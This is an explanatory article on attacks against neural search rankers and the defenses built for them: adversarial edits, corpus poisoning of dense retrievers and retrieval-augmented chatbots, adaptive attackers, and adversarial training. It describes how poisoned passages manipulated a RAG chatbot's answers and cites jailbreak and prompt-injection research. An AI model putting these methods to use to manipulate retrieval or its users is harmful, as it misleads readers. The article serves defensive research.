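# Adversarial training and detection defenses for neural search ranking

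## How neural search ranks documents, and how attackers promote them

Neural search ranking uses trained neural networks to decide which documents a search system shows for a query, and in which order. Web search engines rely on it, as do chatbots that look up passages before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A high position brings readers and money, so some site owners have always tried to get one by trickery. They used to repeat popular search words on their pages or set up networks of links, which is known as web spam or black-hat search engine optimization. Neural rankers are vulnerable to subtler tricks, and a handful of well-chosen words can lift an irrelevant text by hundreds of positions. A text written or edited for that purpose is an adversarial document. Researchers have tried to defend rankers by training them on such documents, filtering out text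 that reads badly, detecting adversarial documents with classifiers or from the ranker's internal signals, and combining several rankers. How well these defenses work depends on the ranking method and the attack.

### From millions of documents to ten

A collection can hold millions of documents, and running a large neural network over all of them for every query would take too much computation. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, a two-stage pipeline. A first-stage retriever makes a quick, rough selection of some hundreds of candidates from the whole collection. A reranker then processes the candidates more closely and puts them in their final order.

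The classic first-stage retriever is BM25, a scoring formula without a neural network. It adds up a weight for each query word that occurs in the document. Rare words weigh more, each repetition adds less than the one before, and matches count for less in long documents. BM25 is fast but purely lexical, so a document that says "automobile" but never "car" scores nothing for the query word "car".

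A dense retriever avoids that problem. It turns the query and each passage into separate vectors, typically lists of several hundred numbers, and compares the two. With E(q) for the vector of query q and E(p) for the vector of passage p, the score is the dot product

s(q, p) = E(q) · E(p),

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Some models use the cosine instead, which is the same dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count. The system can compute all passage vectors in advance. A search then takes one new vector, for the query, and a fast comparison with the stored ones.

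The reranker lacks this convenience because it reads the query and document together, as one input, to compute a single score f(q, d). Reading them together lets it compare each word of the query with each word of the document, which greatly improves the ranking. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) reports results on MS MARCO, a standard test collection of about 8.8 million web passages with real queries from the Bing search engine. The metric is MRR@10, the average over queries of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, with a query counting as 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten. BM25 alone scored 18.4 on a scale of 100. When MiniLM, a small public reranker, reordered BM25's top thousand passages, the score rose to 39.5.

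An invented example shows what comes out at the end. The query is "how long is a passport valid".

| Rank | Document | f(q, d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An adult passport is valid for ten years. | 9.2 |
| 2 | Renew your passport six months before it expires. | 5.1 |
| 3 | A short history of the passport. | 1.4 |
| 4 | Suitcases and travel bags, now half price. | −6.3 |

Suppose the luggage shop changes its text so that the fourth score rises to 5.2. The advertisement is now in second place. To get there, it only needed to score higher than the renewal advice, not as high as a perfect answer would.

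### Why the score can rise when relevance does not

Training adjusts a ranking model until its scores agree with human relevance labels on a large sample of queries and documents. When texts resemble that sample, a high score usually means the document is relevant. But training does little to constrain the scores of texts that no one would ordinarily write, and an attacker can search among these for irrelevant text that scores high.

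*Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) shows how a few added words can promote an irrelevant passage. For the query "what type of eruption does pavolf have", apparently a misspelling of the volcano Pavlof, a passage about the French and Indian War ranked 998th. It mentions the war's "eruption into a worldwide conflict" but contains nothing about volcanoes. Adding "is known as torvolf" to the start of the passage moved it up to rank 65. Another string, optimized with less regard for fluency, moved it to rank 6.

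Dense retrievers that use the dot product are also vulnerable to passages with very long vectors. The dot product grows with vector length, so such a passage can score well for many queries that it does not answer.

Researchers first found this kind of vulnerability in image classifiers, where it is easier to exploit. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows how the output responds to a slight change in each pixel, and shifts all the pixels a little in the useful direction. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because a word can only be replaced with another whole word. Following the gradient through the space of word vectors usually leads to a point that matches no word. Moving from there to the nearest word may lose the effect, and *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that it tends to produce incoherent text. Text attacks therefore use the gradient to guess which replacements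 look promising, then run the model on these candidates to see which ones raise the score, which takes a lot of computation. Text changes are also harder to hide, because readers can see a replaced word but not a tiny change in a pixel.

### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker can change

A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Wu and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the relevance scores, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the positions in the result list, as with a public search engine.

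Attackers who can't see inside a ranking model usually train a surrogate to imitate it. They send the target many queries, record the rankings and train the surrogate to reproduce them. They then attack the surrogate, to which they have full (white-box) access, hoping that the same attack will work on the target. Liu, Kang and colleagues trained a surrogate that agreed with its target on 77% of the top ten passages, using rankings without scores. Often no surrogate is necessary, because many deployed systems use public retrievers, one of which has more than 300 million downloads, as Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025) point out in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*. They assume white-box access for this reason, and also because they want to know how badly a retriever can fail, which a weak attacker cannot show.

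Attacks also differ in what they change. Some edit an existing document, such as the luggage page if the attacker owns it, to raise its rank for a particular query. These attacks usually target the reranker, and experiments mostly start from documents that are already among the candidates. This favors the attacker because, as Chen and colleagues concede, an edit aimed at the reranker is useless if the first-stage retriever never passes the document on.

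The other kind, corpus poisoning, inserts new adversarial passages into the searched collection without changing the model or its training data. It suits collections that anyone can contribute to, such as Wikipedia or Reddit. It targets the dense retriever, and a single passage may be retrieved for many queries.

### Edits aimed at the reranker

The crudest edit is to paste the query into the document. It works extremely well. Wu and colleagues overwrote a stretch of each document with query words, and 93.1% of long documents and 99.5% of short passages moved up. A variant that stitched in sentences from higher-ranked documents raised 70.9% and 59.9%. (An attacker can also work in the opposite direction and slip unrelated content into a document that ranks well on its merits.)

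Queries pasted into a passage are easy to spot. In tests by Liu, Kang and colleagues, three annotators judged whether passages looked normal, and those that opened with the query averaged 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The more elaborate attacks on rerankers are largely attempts to get the same ranking boost with less obvious changes to the text.

PRADA, by Wu and colleagues, is a black-box, decision-based word substitution attack that replaces a limited number of a document's important words with synonyms. It uses a surrogate model to find the words that matter most for the score, and keeps a replacement only if the document's position in the target model's ranking improves. PRADA raised the rank of 96.7% of long documents while changing 4% of their words, and of 91.4% of short passages while changing 7.8%. These success rates count any document that climbs by at least one position.

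PAT, from Liu, Kang and colleagues, leaves a passage's original words unchanged and adds a short trigger at the start, six words long in their main experiments. They optimized the trigger on a surrogate model to balance a high ranking score against reading fluently and fitting the passage. These last two requirements make the trigger harder to notice but weaken the attack. Against MiniLM, PAT moved 15.2% of the worst-ranked passages into the top 100, compared with 33.4% without the two requirements. Dropping them, however, reduced the annotators' average score for looking normal from 0.70 to 0.12.

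IDEM, from Chen and colleagues, uses a generative language model to write short sentences that connect the query to the document. A separate step then chooses which sentence to insert and where, balancing how well it fits the surrounding text against the relevance score a surrogate ranking model gives the modified document. The surrogate is not involved in writing the sentences, so they read as ordinary prose, though they are somewhat off topic.

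Chen and colleagues ran these attacks against the same MiniLM reranker, using 1,000 queries and a closely matched surrogate model for the three methods that need one. The figures below show how many target passages reached the top ten. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts the words of a text on average, and high values mean that the text reads unnaturally.

| Attack | What it changes | Top ten, from ranks 51–100 | Top ten, from the last five of 1,000 | Perplexity (ranks 51–100) |
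|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 37.3 |
| Query insertion | Adds the query at the start | 86.9% | 47.8% | 45.4 |
| PRADA | Replaces up to 20 tokens | 3.5% | 0.02% | 94.4 |
| PAT | Adds up to 12 tokens at the start | 30.6% | 6.2% | 50.9 |
| IDEM | Adds a linking sentence | 87.4% | 54.3% | 36.4 |

Most of PRADA's target documents climb in the ranking, but hardly any get high enough for a user to see them, and the synonyms more than double the perplexity. In PRADA's own evaluation, the edits were almost unnoticeable, with annotators scoring the attacked documents 0.85 for looking normal and the originals 0.88. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the scores were 0.45 and 0.69. Length probably accounts for part of the difference. The first group of annotators read web documents from a dataset where the average is more than 1,100 words, while the second read passages from a collection where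 the average is 58, and an odd synonym is easier to notice in a short text.

IDEM's text is as fluent as the original, and slightly more so by this measure. IDEM also depends less on a good surrogate. When Chen and colleagues trained the surrogate on an unrelated dataset, without access to the target model, IDEM still brought 65.3% of the easier target documents into the top ten, compared with 2.7% for PAT. They designed IDEM and ran the comparison themselves, so the exact margins deserve some caution, but the gap is wide enough to treat PRADA and PAT as outdated. A defense that stops PRADA has stopped a 2022 attack that IDEM surpassed within about a year.

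### Passages planted in the collection

HotFlip is an older technique from text classification that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one token (a word or a piece of a word) with another. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied it to dense retrievers in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. Their white-box attack starts with an ordinary passage and replaces its tokens over thousands of steps to raise its average dot product with a set of training queries. To produce several passages, the attacker groups similar queries and creates one passage for each group. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that the attack requires a complete training set of queries and relies on the passages also working for unseen queries.

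An attack succeeded if at least one adversarial passage ranked in the top 20. Against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled data, a single planted passage succeeded for 84.2% of unseen questions in Natural Questions, a collection with 2.6 million passages. Against a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, one passage succeeded for only 0.5% of the questions, and fifty succeeded for 80.9%. Against DPR, a retriever trained on labelled questions, fifty passages succeeded for 18.8%. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded for at least half of the questions against every dense retriever in the main test.

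Two findings limit the danger. First, passages optimized against one model rarely worked on another. The success rate was below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, so a surrogate model is of little help here. Second, the attack failed against BM25. When Zhong and colleagues optimized passages against it, the optimization produced texts such as the word "what" repeated fifty times, and none of them reached the top results. The passages optimized against dense retrievers were also gibberish, but the retrievers scored them highly. The BM25 result doesn't cover stuffing a page with the words of one particular query, because the passages had to serve whole groups of queries.

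GASLITE, which Ben-Tov and Sharif presented at a security conference in October 2025, has since replaced this attack as the harder test. The adversarial passage has two parts: a fixed text that the attacker wants people to see, and an optimized trigger of about 100 tokens behind it. The attacker has a sample of n queries of the targeted kind, q₁ to qₙ, and looks for the passage p that maximizes

[(E(q₁) + E(q₂) + … + E(qₙ)) / n] · E(p).

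The expression in square brackets is the mean of the query vectors, so the passage's vector should point in the same direction as the average query. Zhong and colleagues were already maximizing the same quantity, because the average of n dot products equals the dot product with the average. GASLITE is stronger because it searches better. It exchanges several tokens per round, bases its guesses on steadier gradient estimates, and rejects token sequences that would change when someone saves them as text and the retriever reads them in again. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute much of the older attack's weakness in their tests to the lack of this last check, which matters because an attacker can upload only text.

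Attack success is measured as appeared@10, the share of queries for which at least one adversarial passage is among the top ten results. All figures here are for systems without defenses. When the attacker knew the exact query, GASLITE always ranked first on all nine retrievers, while the HotFlip-style attack reached the top ten in 27% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A more realistic attacker knows only the subject of the queries, such as Harry Potter, and must target queries not seen in advance. In this setting, ten passages among 8.8 million were enough for an average appeared@10 above 50% on six of the nine retrievers. The attack was much weaker when it targeted all queries, with a hundred passages giving an appeared@10 between 5% and 20% on most models.

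These experiments also showed that Contriever, the retriever behind much of the earlier evidence, is unusually easy to attack. Retrievers that use the dot product were generally more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif also computed how well an attack would work if the attacker could insert the mean query vectors directly, without having to find text that produces them. GASLITE already achieved most of that success, so a better search for text that matches those vectors would probably add little.

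Researchers also tested the attack outside the benchmark in two case studies. In one, they took ten adversarial passages they had already made to target Harry Potter queries and hid them in the text of the novels, which a chat application used as its knowledge base. The application split the books into chunks using its own method and searched them with the public retriever the passages were designed to attack. At least one adversarial passage reached the top three results for 65% of the 20 test questions, and 35% of the chatbot's answers became negative about the character.

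The other case concerns a fictional mobile phone, advertised as deleting your most important photos and setting alarms for three in the morning. Ben-Tov and Sharif had a language model write 150 questions that a buyer might ask, then used half to guide the attack and the other half to test it. The collection held about 8 million passages, including 200 advertisements for competing brands. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten. Ten copies with optimized triggers did so for 76.2% of the test questions, about as often as the iPhone (75.0%), which had well over 100,000 passages associated with it. The study was a simulation with machine-written questions, and the attacker could read the retriever's weights. The triggers are nonsense text and their vectors can be conspicuously long, so Ben-Tov and Sharif also built fluent and norm-limited variants for systems that check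 for either.

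## How defenses are tested, and what an adaptive attacker is

Tests of a defense have to measure how well attacks still work and how much the defense worsens ordinary search results. Researchers measure both in several ways, and the choice of metric can make the same defense look strong or nearly useless. The choice of attack matters at least as much. Many tests use static attacks, which do not take the defense into account. These tests cannot show how well the defense works against an adaptive attacker, who knows about it and optimizes documents to get past it.

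### What the measures count

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal, but the goals differ widely. In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) ran PRADA, PAT and IDEM against the MiniLM reranker on 3,489 test queries, and each attack targeted one document per query. When any rise in rank counted as success, PRADA succeeded for 93% of the queries, PAT for 96% and IDEM for 99.5%, so the three look almost equally dangerous. The same group's earlier comparison counted only places in the top ten, and the rates for the easier targets ranged from 3.5% for PRADA to 87.4% for IDEM.

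Counting an attack as successful only if it moves its target document into the top ten can also mislead. PRADA seldom does this even without a defense, so a defense that cuts its success rate to zero may have prevented almost no successful attacks. A success rate under defense means little without the undefended rate for the same targets and goal.

Researchers usually measure the damage to search quality by computing MRR@10 on clean lists and again on lists that contain adversarial documents. This can miss a successful attack. When the luggage advertisement rose to second place in the passport example, the query's reciprocal rank stayed at 1 because the correct answer was still first. It would have dropped to 1/2 only if the advertisement had reached first place. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, MRR@10 fell from 0.392 to 0.360 when each list of up to a thousand candidates contained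 up to three adversarial documents. A drop that small can occur even when the attack has promoted a good deal of spam. A defense can also lower MRR when nobody is attacking, so a complete test measures it on both clean and attacked lists, with and without the defense.

Researchers often report a detector's accuracy on equal numbers of original and adversarial documents, but in a real candidate list nearly every document is legitimate. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 98% of each kind. Given 1,000 candidates, three of them adversarial, it will probably catch all three but also remove about 20 legitimate documents. Most of these removals do no harm, because the documents would have ranked low anyway. But if one of them is the only relevant passage, the query's reciprocal rank drops to 0. Accuracy over the whole list is no better a measure, since a detector that removes nothing would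 still be correct on 99.7% of these documents. In the benchmark, the classifier with the highest accuracy on balanced pairs, 99.4%, left MRR@10 lower than it was under the attacks with no detector.

### A benchmark for detectors

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark from MS MARCO passages. They drew 50,000 queries at random from the training set and split the 6,980 development queries evenly between validation and testing. For each query, BM25 selected up to 1,000 candidates and MiniLM reordered them. The researchers then picked three different documents at random from those ranked 51st or lower and altered each with a different attack. They kept an attacked document only if MiniLM ranked it above its original version. This left 143,897 adversarial documents for training, 10,079 for validation and 10,065 for testing, each paired with its original.

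The benchmark has two tasks. In the point-wise task, the detector classifies one document at a time, with or without the query, and the score is its accuracy on an equal mix of original and adversarial documents. In the list-wise task, it checks all of BM25's candidates for a query and discards those it flags as adversarial before MiniLM ranks the rest, and the score is MRR. Chen and colleagues tuned the detectors' thresholds separately for the two tasks, because the threshold for discarding a document must be much stricter when almost all the documents are originals.

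The dataset is divided by attack, so researchers can train a detector on PAT and test it on PRADA. This is its most useful feature, because a defender rarely knows which attack will come next. But Chen and colleagues warn that some of the adversarial documents, probably PRADA's, may not rise at all on another computer, because they gained so little that tiny numerical differences can cancel the effect. Detecting one of these counts as much as detecting an advertisement ranked first. The list-wise task also skips the first stage of the search, so an edited document stays among the candidates even if BM25 would no longer retrieve it. Most importantly, the attacks targeted only the reranker and did not try to avoid the detector being tested, so the benchmark measures performance against static attacks.

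### An attacker who knows the defense

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is fully specified. The attacker may use all knowledge of the defense and is limited only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and change. If the defenders later change the defense, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and they need a new one.

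For a ranker protected by a detector, the attacker's aim can be written as a formula. Let f(q, d′) be the ranking score of the edited document d′ for query q, and let g(d′) be the detector's suspicion, with high values for documents that look adversarial. The attacker looks for the permitted edit that maximizes

f(q, d′) − λ · g(d′),

where λ is a positive number that sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. Suppose the luggage shop has three versions of its page, and the detector removes everything with a suspicion above 0.5. (The numbers are invented.)

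| Version | f(q, d′) | g(d′) | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query pasted in | 9.5 | 0.95 | 8.55 | 0 | −9.5 |
| Linking sentence | 6.0 | 0.30 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Slight rewording | 2.0 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With λ = 1, the attacker chooses the pasted query, which the detector removes. With λ = 20, the attacker chooses the slight rewording, which passes the detector but ranks below the renewal advice. With λ = 10, the attacker chooses the linking sentence, which passes the detector and ranks second. The attacker doesn't know the right λ in advance, so has to try several values.

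The formula adapts an older one for images, in which the penalty is the size of the change to the picture. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe the older form in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They also warn that an extra term can make the search harder, and that some published tests failed because their objective didn't measure success well. Here, suspicion scores of 0.49 and 0.05 both get through, but the formula still rewards the attacker for lowering the score. If the search fails, the objective may be at fault, and the defense may still be weak.

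PAT already includes a penalty of this sort, because it requires the trigger to read fluently. It is therefore partly adapted to perplexity filters, though not to any particular one.

Adversarial training adds no separate detector to evade, so an adaptive attacker runs a new attack on the retrained model. If the weights are available, the attacker uses the model's new gradients. Otherwise, the attacker trains a new surrogate on the defended system's rankings. When the defense combines several rankers, the attacker targets their combined score.

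One attack is rarely enough for a fair test. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends running many and keeping the most successful one for each input. If two attacks succeed on opposite halves of the queries, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every query.

### Where published tests fall short

Many published defenses in other areas of machine learning have failed against stronger adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen classifier defenses published at leading conferences and circumvented all of them, substantially reducing the claimed accuracy. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. The stronger attacks needed only well-known tools. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve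 defenses for language models, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

Neither study tested rankers, so their numbers don't apply to ranking. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, and they relied largely on other search methods and human testers for their results. They also gave the attacker generous computing resources, because they wanted to know whether a defense can be broken, not how much that would cost. For a spammer with a small budget, the cost may decide whether the attack is worthwhile. But the faults they found in earlier tests also appear in research on ranking.

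One way to test a defense is to reuse old attack examples. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on protecting Google's language model from instructions hidden in the text it reads, notes that many academic evaluations rely on non-adaptive attacks. Reuse is especially misleading for a retrained ranker, because an old adversarial document exploits the old model's weak points and may stop working even if the new model has just as many elsewhere. For example, Zhong and colleagues' adversarial passages almost never transferred between the two versions of Contriever, although neither version had a defense. By this test, almost any retraining would look like excellent protection.

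A related fault is testing a defense only against the attack used to train it. In the benchmark, classifiers trained on a single attack recognized that attack almost perfectly but mostly did little better than chance on the others. Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained on an attack that does not reliably find adversarial examples do not resist stronger attacks. In several cases, models that combined adversarial training with a new defense were less robust than models that used adversarial training alone.

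Some tests also hide the defense from the attacker. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows how the system works, because secrets leak and a defense should still hold up when they do. A search engine can keep its detector secret, which slows attackers down because they may have to wait for the engine to revisit a page before they see the effect of an edit. But an attacker who can edit a page repeatedly and watch its position can also see the detector's decisions, because the versions it rejects disappear from the results.

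### Attacks through an embedding API

Keeping the weights secret also gives less protection than one might hope. OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small is available only through an API that takes text and returns vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) attacked it without access to gradients, using *TROPT*, their toolkit for optimizing short texts against models. They adapted a random search method others had developed for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. As in the GASLITE experiments, they planted ten passages among about 8 million and targeted queries about Harry Potter. For most of the queries held back for testing, at least one planted passage reached the top ten.

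This was a small proof of concept on one topic, against a system without defenses. The attacker also has to know which embedding model the search system uses, and the API returns the complete vector, which a public search engine does not. But the lack of gradients may not be much of an obstacle. In the same work, Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on jailbreaks. The best method without gradients had an average rank of about 5, close to the 4.5 of GCG, a standard white-box method related to HotFlip. The order was very similar when the comparison was repeated on corpus poisoning.

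They also note that research on corpus poisoning still relies largely on weaker optimizers than those available for jailbreaks. A defense that withstands a HotFlip-style attack may therefore succeed because the attack uses an outdated optimizer.

### Authors who edit over many rounds

Most site owners adapt by looking at the results, editing their pages and looking again, rather than by solving optimization problems. This requires no knowledge of the ranking model. Research on this kind of adaptation relies on organized competitions, and *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) gives an overview of it.

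Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, held such a competition among 52 students. Five or six students competed for each of 31 queries, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Over eight rounds, they wrote texts of up to 150 words and earned course credit for high positions. Everyone started with the same example of a relevant document, and from the second round on they saw the previous ranking and all the competing texts. They knew nothing about the ranking model, which combined 25 features of the text using LambdaMART, a method based on many decision trees. The organizers penalized texts that human annotators judged to be stuffed with keywords.

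The students who lost copied the winners. Their texts moved closer to earlier winning texts in share of query words, variety of vocabulary and other features, whether they had started above or below them. Raifer and colleagues use a game-theoretic model to explain why this makes sense. The model places all possible documents along a line, with scores that rise to a single peak and then fall. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) points out that repeating query words can work like this, because more repetition helps until a quality check starts to penalize it. In the model, the winner has no reason to move, but an author who has lost to a document further to the right knows that moving left cannot help. Moving toward the winner keeps the author's largest possible regret small, where regret is the difference between what the author gained and what the best response would have gained with full knowledge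 of the ranker.

LambdaMART does not have a single peak, but the students could not know that and behaved as the model predicts. The pattern was so regular that a classifier could predict which previous losers would win next without using any information about the ranker. It labeled 87.8% of the texts correctly, compared with 75.3% for always predicting a loss.

The share of relevant documents and the quality of the ranking both fell over the rounds. This was partly because of the competition for rank, and partly because some students added noise and irrelevant material after the organizers began, in the second round, to demote texts that resembled the original example.

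Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, used the students' texts to ask which rankers such editing disturbs least. They began with linear rankers, which multiply each feature of a document by a weight and add up the results. If w is the list of weights, d the document's features and v the change an author makes to them, then

|f(d + v) − f(d)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖v‖,

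where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. The same edit can therefore move the score less when the weights are small. Regularization, a standard training technique that penalizes large weights, should make rankings steadier, and in the experiments it did. Limiting the number and size of LambdaMART's trees had a similar effect. When Goren and colleagues compared the two types of ranker, the top document changed between consecutive rounds in 40% of cases with RankSVM, a linear method, and in 60% with LambdaMART. The linear ranker was no worse at putting relevant documents first.

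However, this comparison favors the linear ranker. Goren and colleagues applied their rankers to texts that the students had already written in response to a LambdaMART model, rather than holding a new competition. Nobody had tried to beat RankSVM, so it faced only a static attack. A steady ranker is also not necessarily correct, since a good ranker should react when an author really improves a page.

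Copying the winner happens on the web as well as among students. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found that web documents that rose to first place had become more similar to earlier top documents for the same query. Defenders can also use past changes in a collection to help estimate relevance. Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues (2023) did so in *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations*, and their approach substantially outperformed leading methods that were not designed for manipulated documents.

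Software can now do the editing. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2020) presented a method that replaces one passage of a document to raise its rank while preserving its quality, guided only by observed rankings. More recent experiments let language models compete as authors, and *CSP* (2025) provides a simulator for such contests. According to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), these models also imitate the winner, whether they compete with people or with each other. The same paper cites evidence that rankers built on language models favor text written by language models, which gives human authors a reason to let a model write for them.

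In earlier work, language models given only a few examples in their prompt matched human authors in a single round. *RLRF* (2025) trained the models with reinforcement learning, using the ranker's feedback as the reward. Over repeated rounds, the trained models outperformed those that relied on examples. A model trained this way doesn't need a description of the defense, because any defense that affects the ranking also affects the reward.

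## Adversarial training of rerankers

Adversarial training changes the ranker itself. The defender attacks the model in advance, adds the attacked documents to the training data and trains the model to rank them where the originals belong. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu and colleagues) calls this one of the most effective defenses against specific attacks seen in training. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for rerankers, called PIAT, that is designed to defend against word substitution attacks. The paper compares PIAT with two simpler methods, random synonym replacement and plain adversarial training.

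### The worst edit within a budget

All three recipes approximate the same two-level problem. Take a document d with M words, and let the attacker replace at most ε · M of them with synonyms, where ε is a fraction between 0 and 1. The set B(d, ε) contains every document that the attacker can produce this way. With θ for the model's weights and L for its training loss, a number that rises as the ranking gets worse, the defender looks for

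min over θ of the average over (q, d) of [ max over d′ in B(d, ε) of L(θ; q, d′) ].

The inner search, in square brackets, finds the edit that increases the current model's loss the most. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that edit. This adjustment can make a different edit the worst one, so the two steps have to alternate.

Suppose the luggage shop from the passport example can make only two edits, A and B, and the defender trains the model once on the more harmful one. (The scores are invented.)

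| Version of the advertisement | Score before training | Score after training on B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −6.3 | −6.4 |
| Edit A | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Edit B | 2.0 | −5.9 |

Before training, edit B gives the advertisement a score of 2.0, which puts it above the history of the passport at 1.4. Training on B lowers that score by 7.9 points but hardly affects A, which is now the shop's most effective edit. The highest score the shop can reach has therefore dropped by only 2.8 points, from 2.0 to −0.8. Someone who retests only B will overestimate the improvement almost threefold.

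Real passages have too many possible edits to check them all. An average MS MARCO passage has 58 words, and if each word has five synonyms, there are about 10²⁹ ways to replace exactly 20 of them. Attack algorithms try only a tiny, promising fraction of these, so the highest loss they find is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The model also never trains on the kinds of edits that the algorithm doesn't try.

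### Random synonyms and plain adversarial training

Random synonym replacement is a form of data augmentation, which enlarges the training set with altered copies. Liu and colleagues made two copies of each document, replacing as many words as the attack would but choosing them at random, and then trained the ranker in the usual way on the larger set. In the formula, an average over random edits replaces the maximum. This method takes little compute because the defender doesn't have to run an attack, but random edits seldom expose the model's worst weaknesses.

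Plain adversarial training does include the inner search. The defender runs an attack, here PRADA by Wu and colleagues, and puts the resulting documents directly into the training set. The model then learns from a pairwise loss, which compares the relevant document with the irrelevant ones. For one query it is

L_nat = −log [ e^f(q, d⁺) / (e^f(q, d⁺) + Σ e^f(q, d⁻)) ],

where d⁺ is the relevant document and the sum runs over the irrelevant documents d⁻. The loss is close to 0 when the relevant document scores far above all the others.

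This loss hardly depends on the order of the irrelevant documents. In the passport example, the four scores were 9.2, 5.1, 1.4 and −6.3, which give a loss of 0.017 if only the first document counts as relevant. When the luggage advertisement rises from −6.3 to 5.2 and takes second place, the loss is still only 0.035, because the correct answer remains far ahead. The attack has succeeded from the shop's point of view, but training on this loss does little to make the model move the advertisement back down.

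### Two kinds of ranking error

PIAT adds a second term to the loss that deals with such movements. Liu and colleagues derive it by splitting the ranker's error under attack into two parts. The natural ranking error, R_nat, is the share of documents in clean lists that the model puts in the wrong position. The boundary ranking error, R_bdy, is the share that the model puts in the right position but that some permitted edit can raise by at least one place. Together they make up the robust ranking error:

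R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy.

If a ranker misplaces three documents in a list of ten, its natural error is 0.3. If permitted edits can raise four of the seven correctly placed documents, the boundary error is 0.4, and the robust error is the sum of the two, 0.7. Ordinary training targets only the natural error, so a ranker can do well on clean lists and still be easy to manipulate.

The boundary error is hard to reduce directly because computing it requires the correct position of every document, and human labels cover very few documents. PIAT instead uses the share of documents that some permitted edit can move up or down. This share is at least as large as the boundary error because it includes every correctly placed document that an edit can raise. If edits in the example can also move two of the three misplaced documents, but no others, the share is 0.6. A ranker is perturbation-invariant when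 the share is zero, meaning that no permitted edit changes its ranking. Estimating the share requires no labels, only the model's own rankings before and after an edit.

An upper bound is useful only if it stays close to the quantity it bounds. Liu and colleagues argue that the gap is never larger than the natural ranking error, which training also reduces. In the example, the gap is 0.2 and the natural error is 0.3. But they overlook correctly placed documents that an edit can lower but not raise, which count toward the bound but not toward either kind of error. The natural error is also very strict, since it counts every document that isn't in exactly the right place. With a hundred candidates, even a good ranker would probably misplace most of them, so the gap can be nearly as large as 1, and the bound is then little help in estimating the boundary error. The analysis is a good reason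 to try the new loss, but it doesn't guarantee how robust the trained model will be.

### The PIAT loss and its three forms

The complete loss is

L = λ L_nat + (1 − λ) L_adv,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the λ in the attacker's formula earlier). The first term is the pairwise loss from before and depends on human labels. The second, L_adv, compares the model's output for a clean candidate list with its output for the same list after an attack on some of the documents. It uses scores instead of positions because positions change in jumps, which gives no gradient to train on.

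Neither term is enough by itself. A model that gave every document the same score would be invariant but useless for ranking, and only the first term prevents this.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to measure the difference between the two lists. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It requires turning the scores into probabilities. For the clean list,

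pᵢ = e^f(q, dᵢ) / Σⱼ e^f(q, dⱼ),

and the attacked list gives p′ᵢ in the same way. The loss is then

KL = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / p′ᵢ),

which is 0 if the attack changes nothing. Liu and colleagues point out a problem with this measure. If one document jumps from the bottom to the top and every other document slips by one place, most of the list is still in the same order and the penalty may be too mild. The formula shows where this comes from. Each document's term has its clean probability pᵢ as a weight, and the luggage advertisement starts with a probability of about 0.0000002. Its own rise therefore adds practically nothing to the loss. Only the probability that the other documents lose has an effect.

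ListNet and ListMLE are older methods for training rankers on whole lists. Both assign a probability to each possible order of the documents, as if the list were filled from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining documents with probability proportional to e^score. The probability of an order is the product of the probabilities of its draws.

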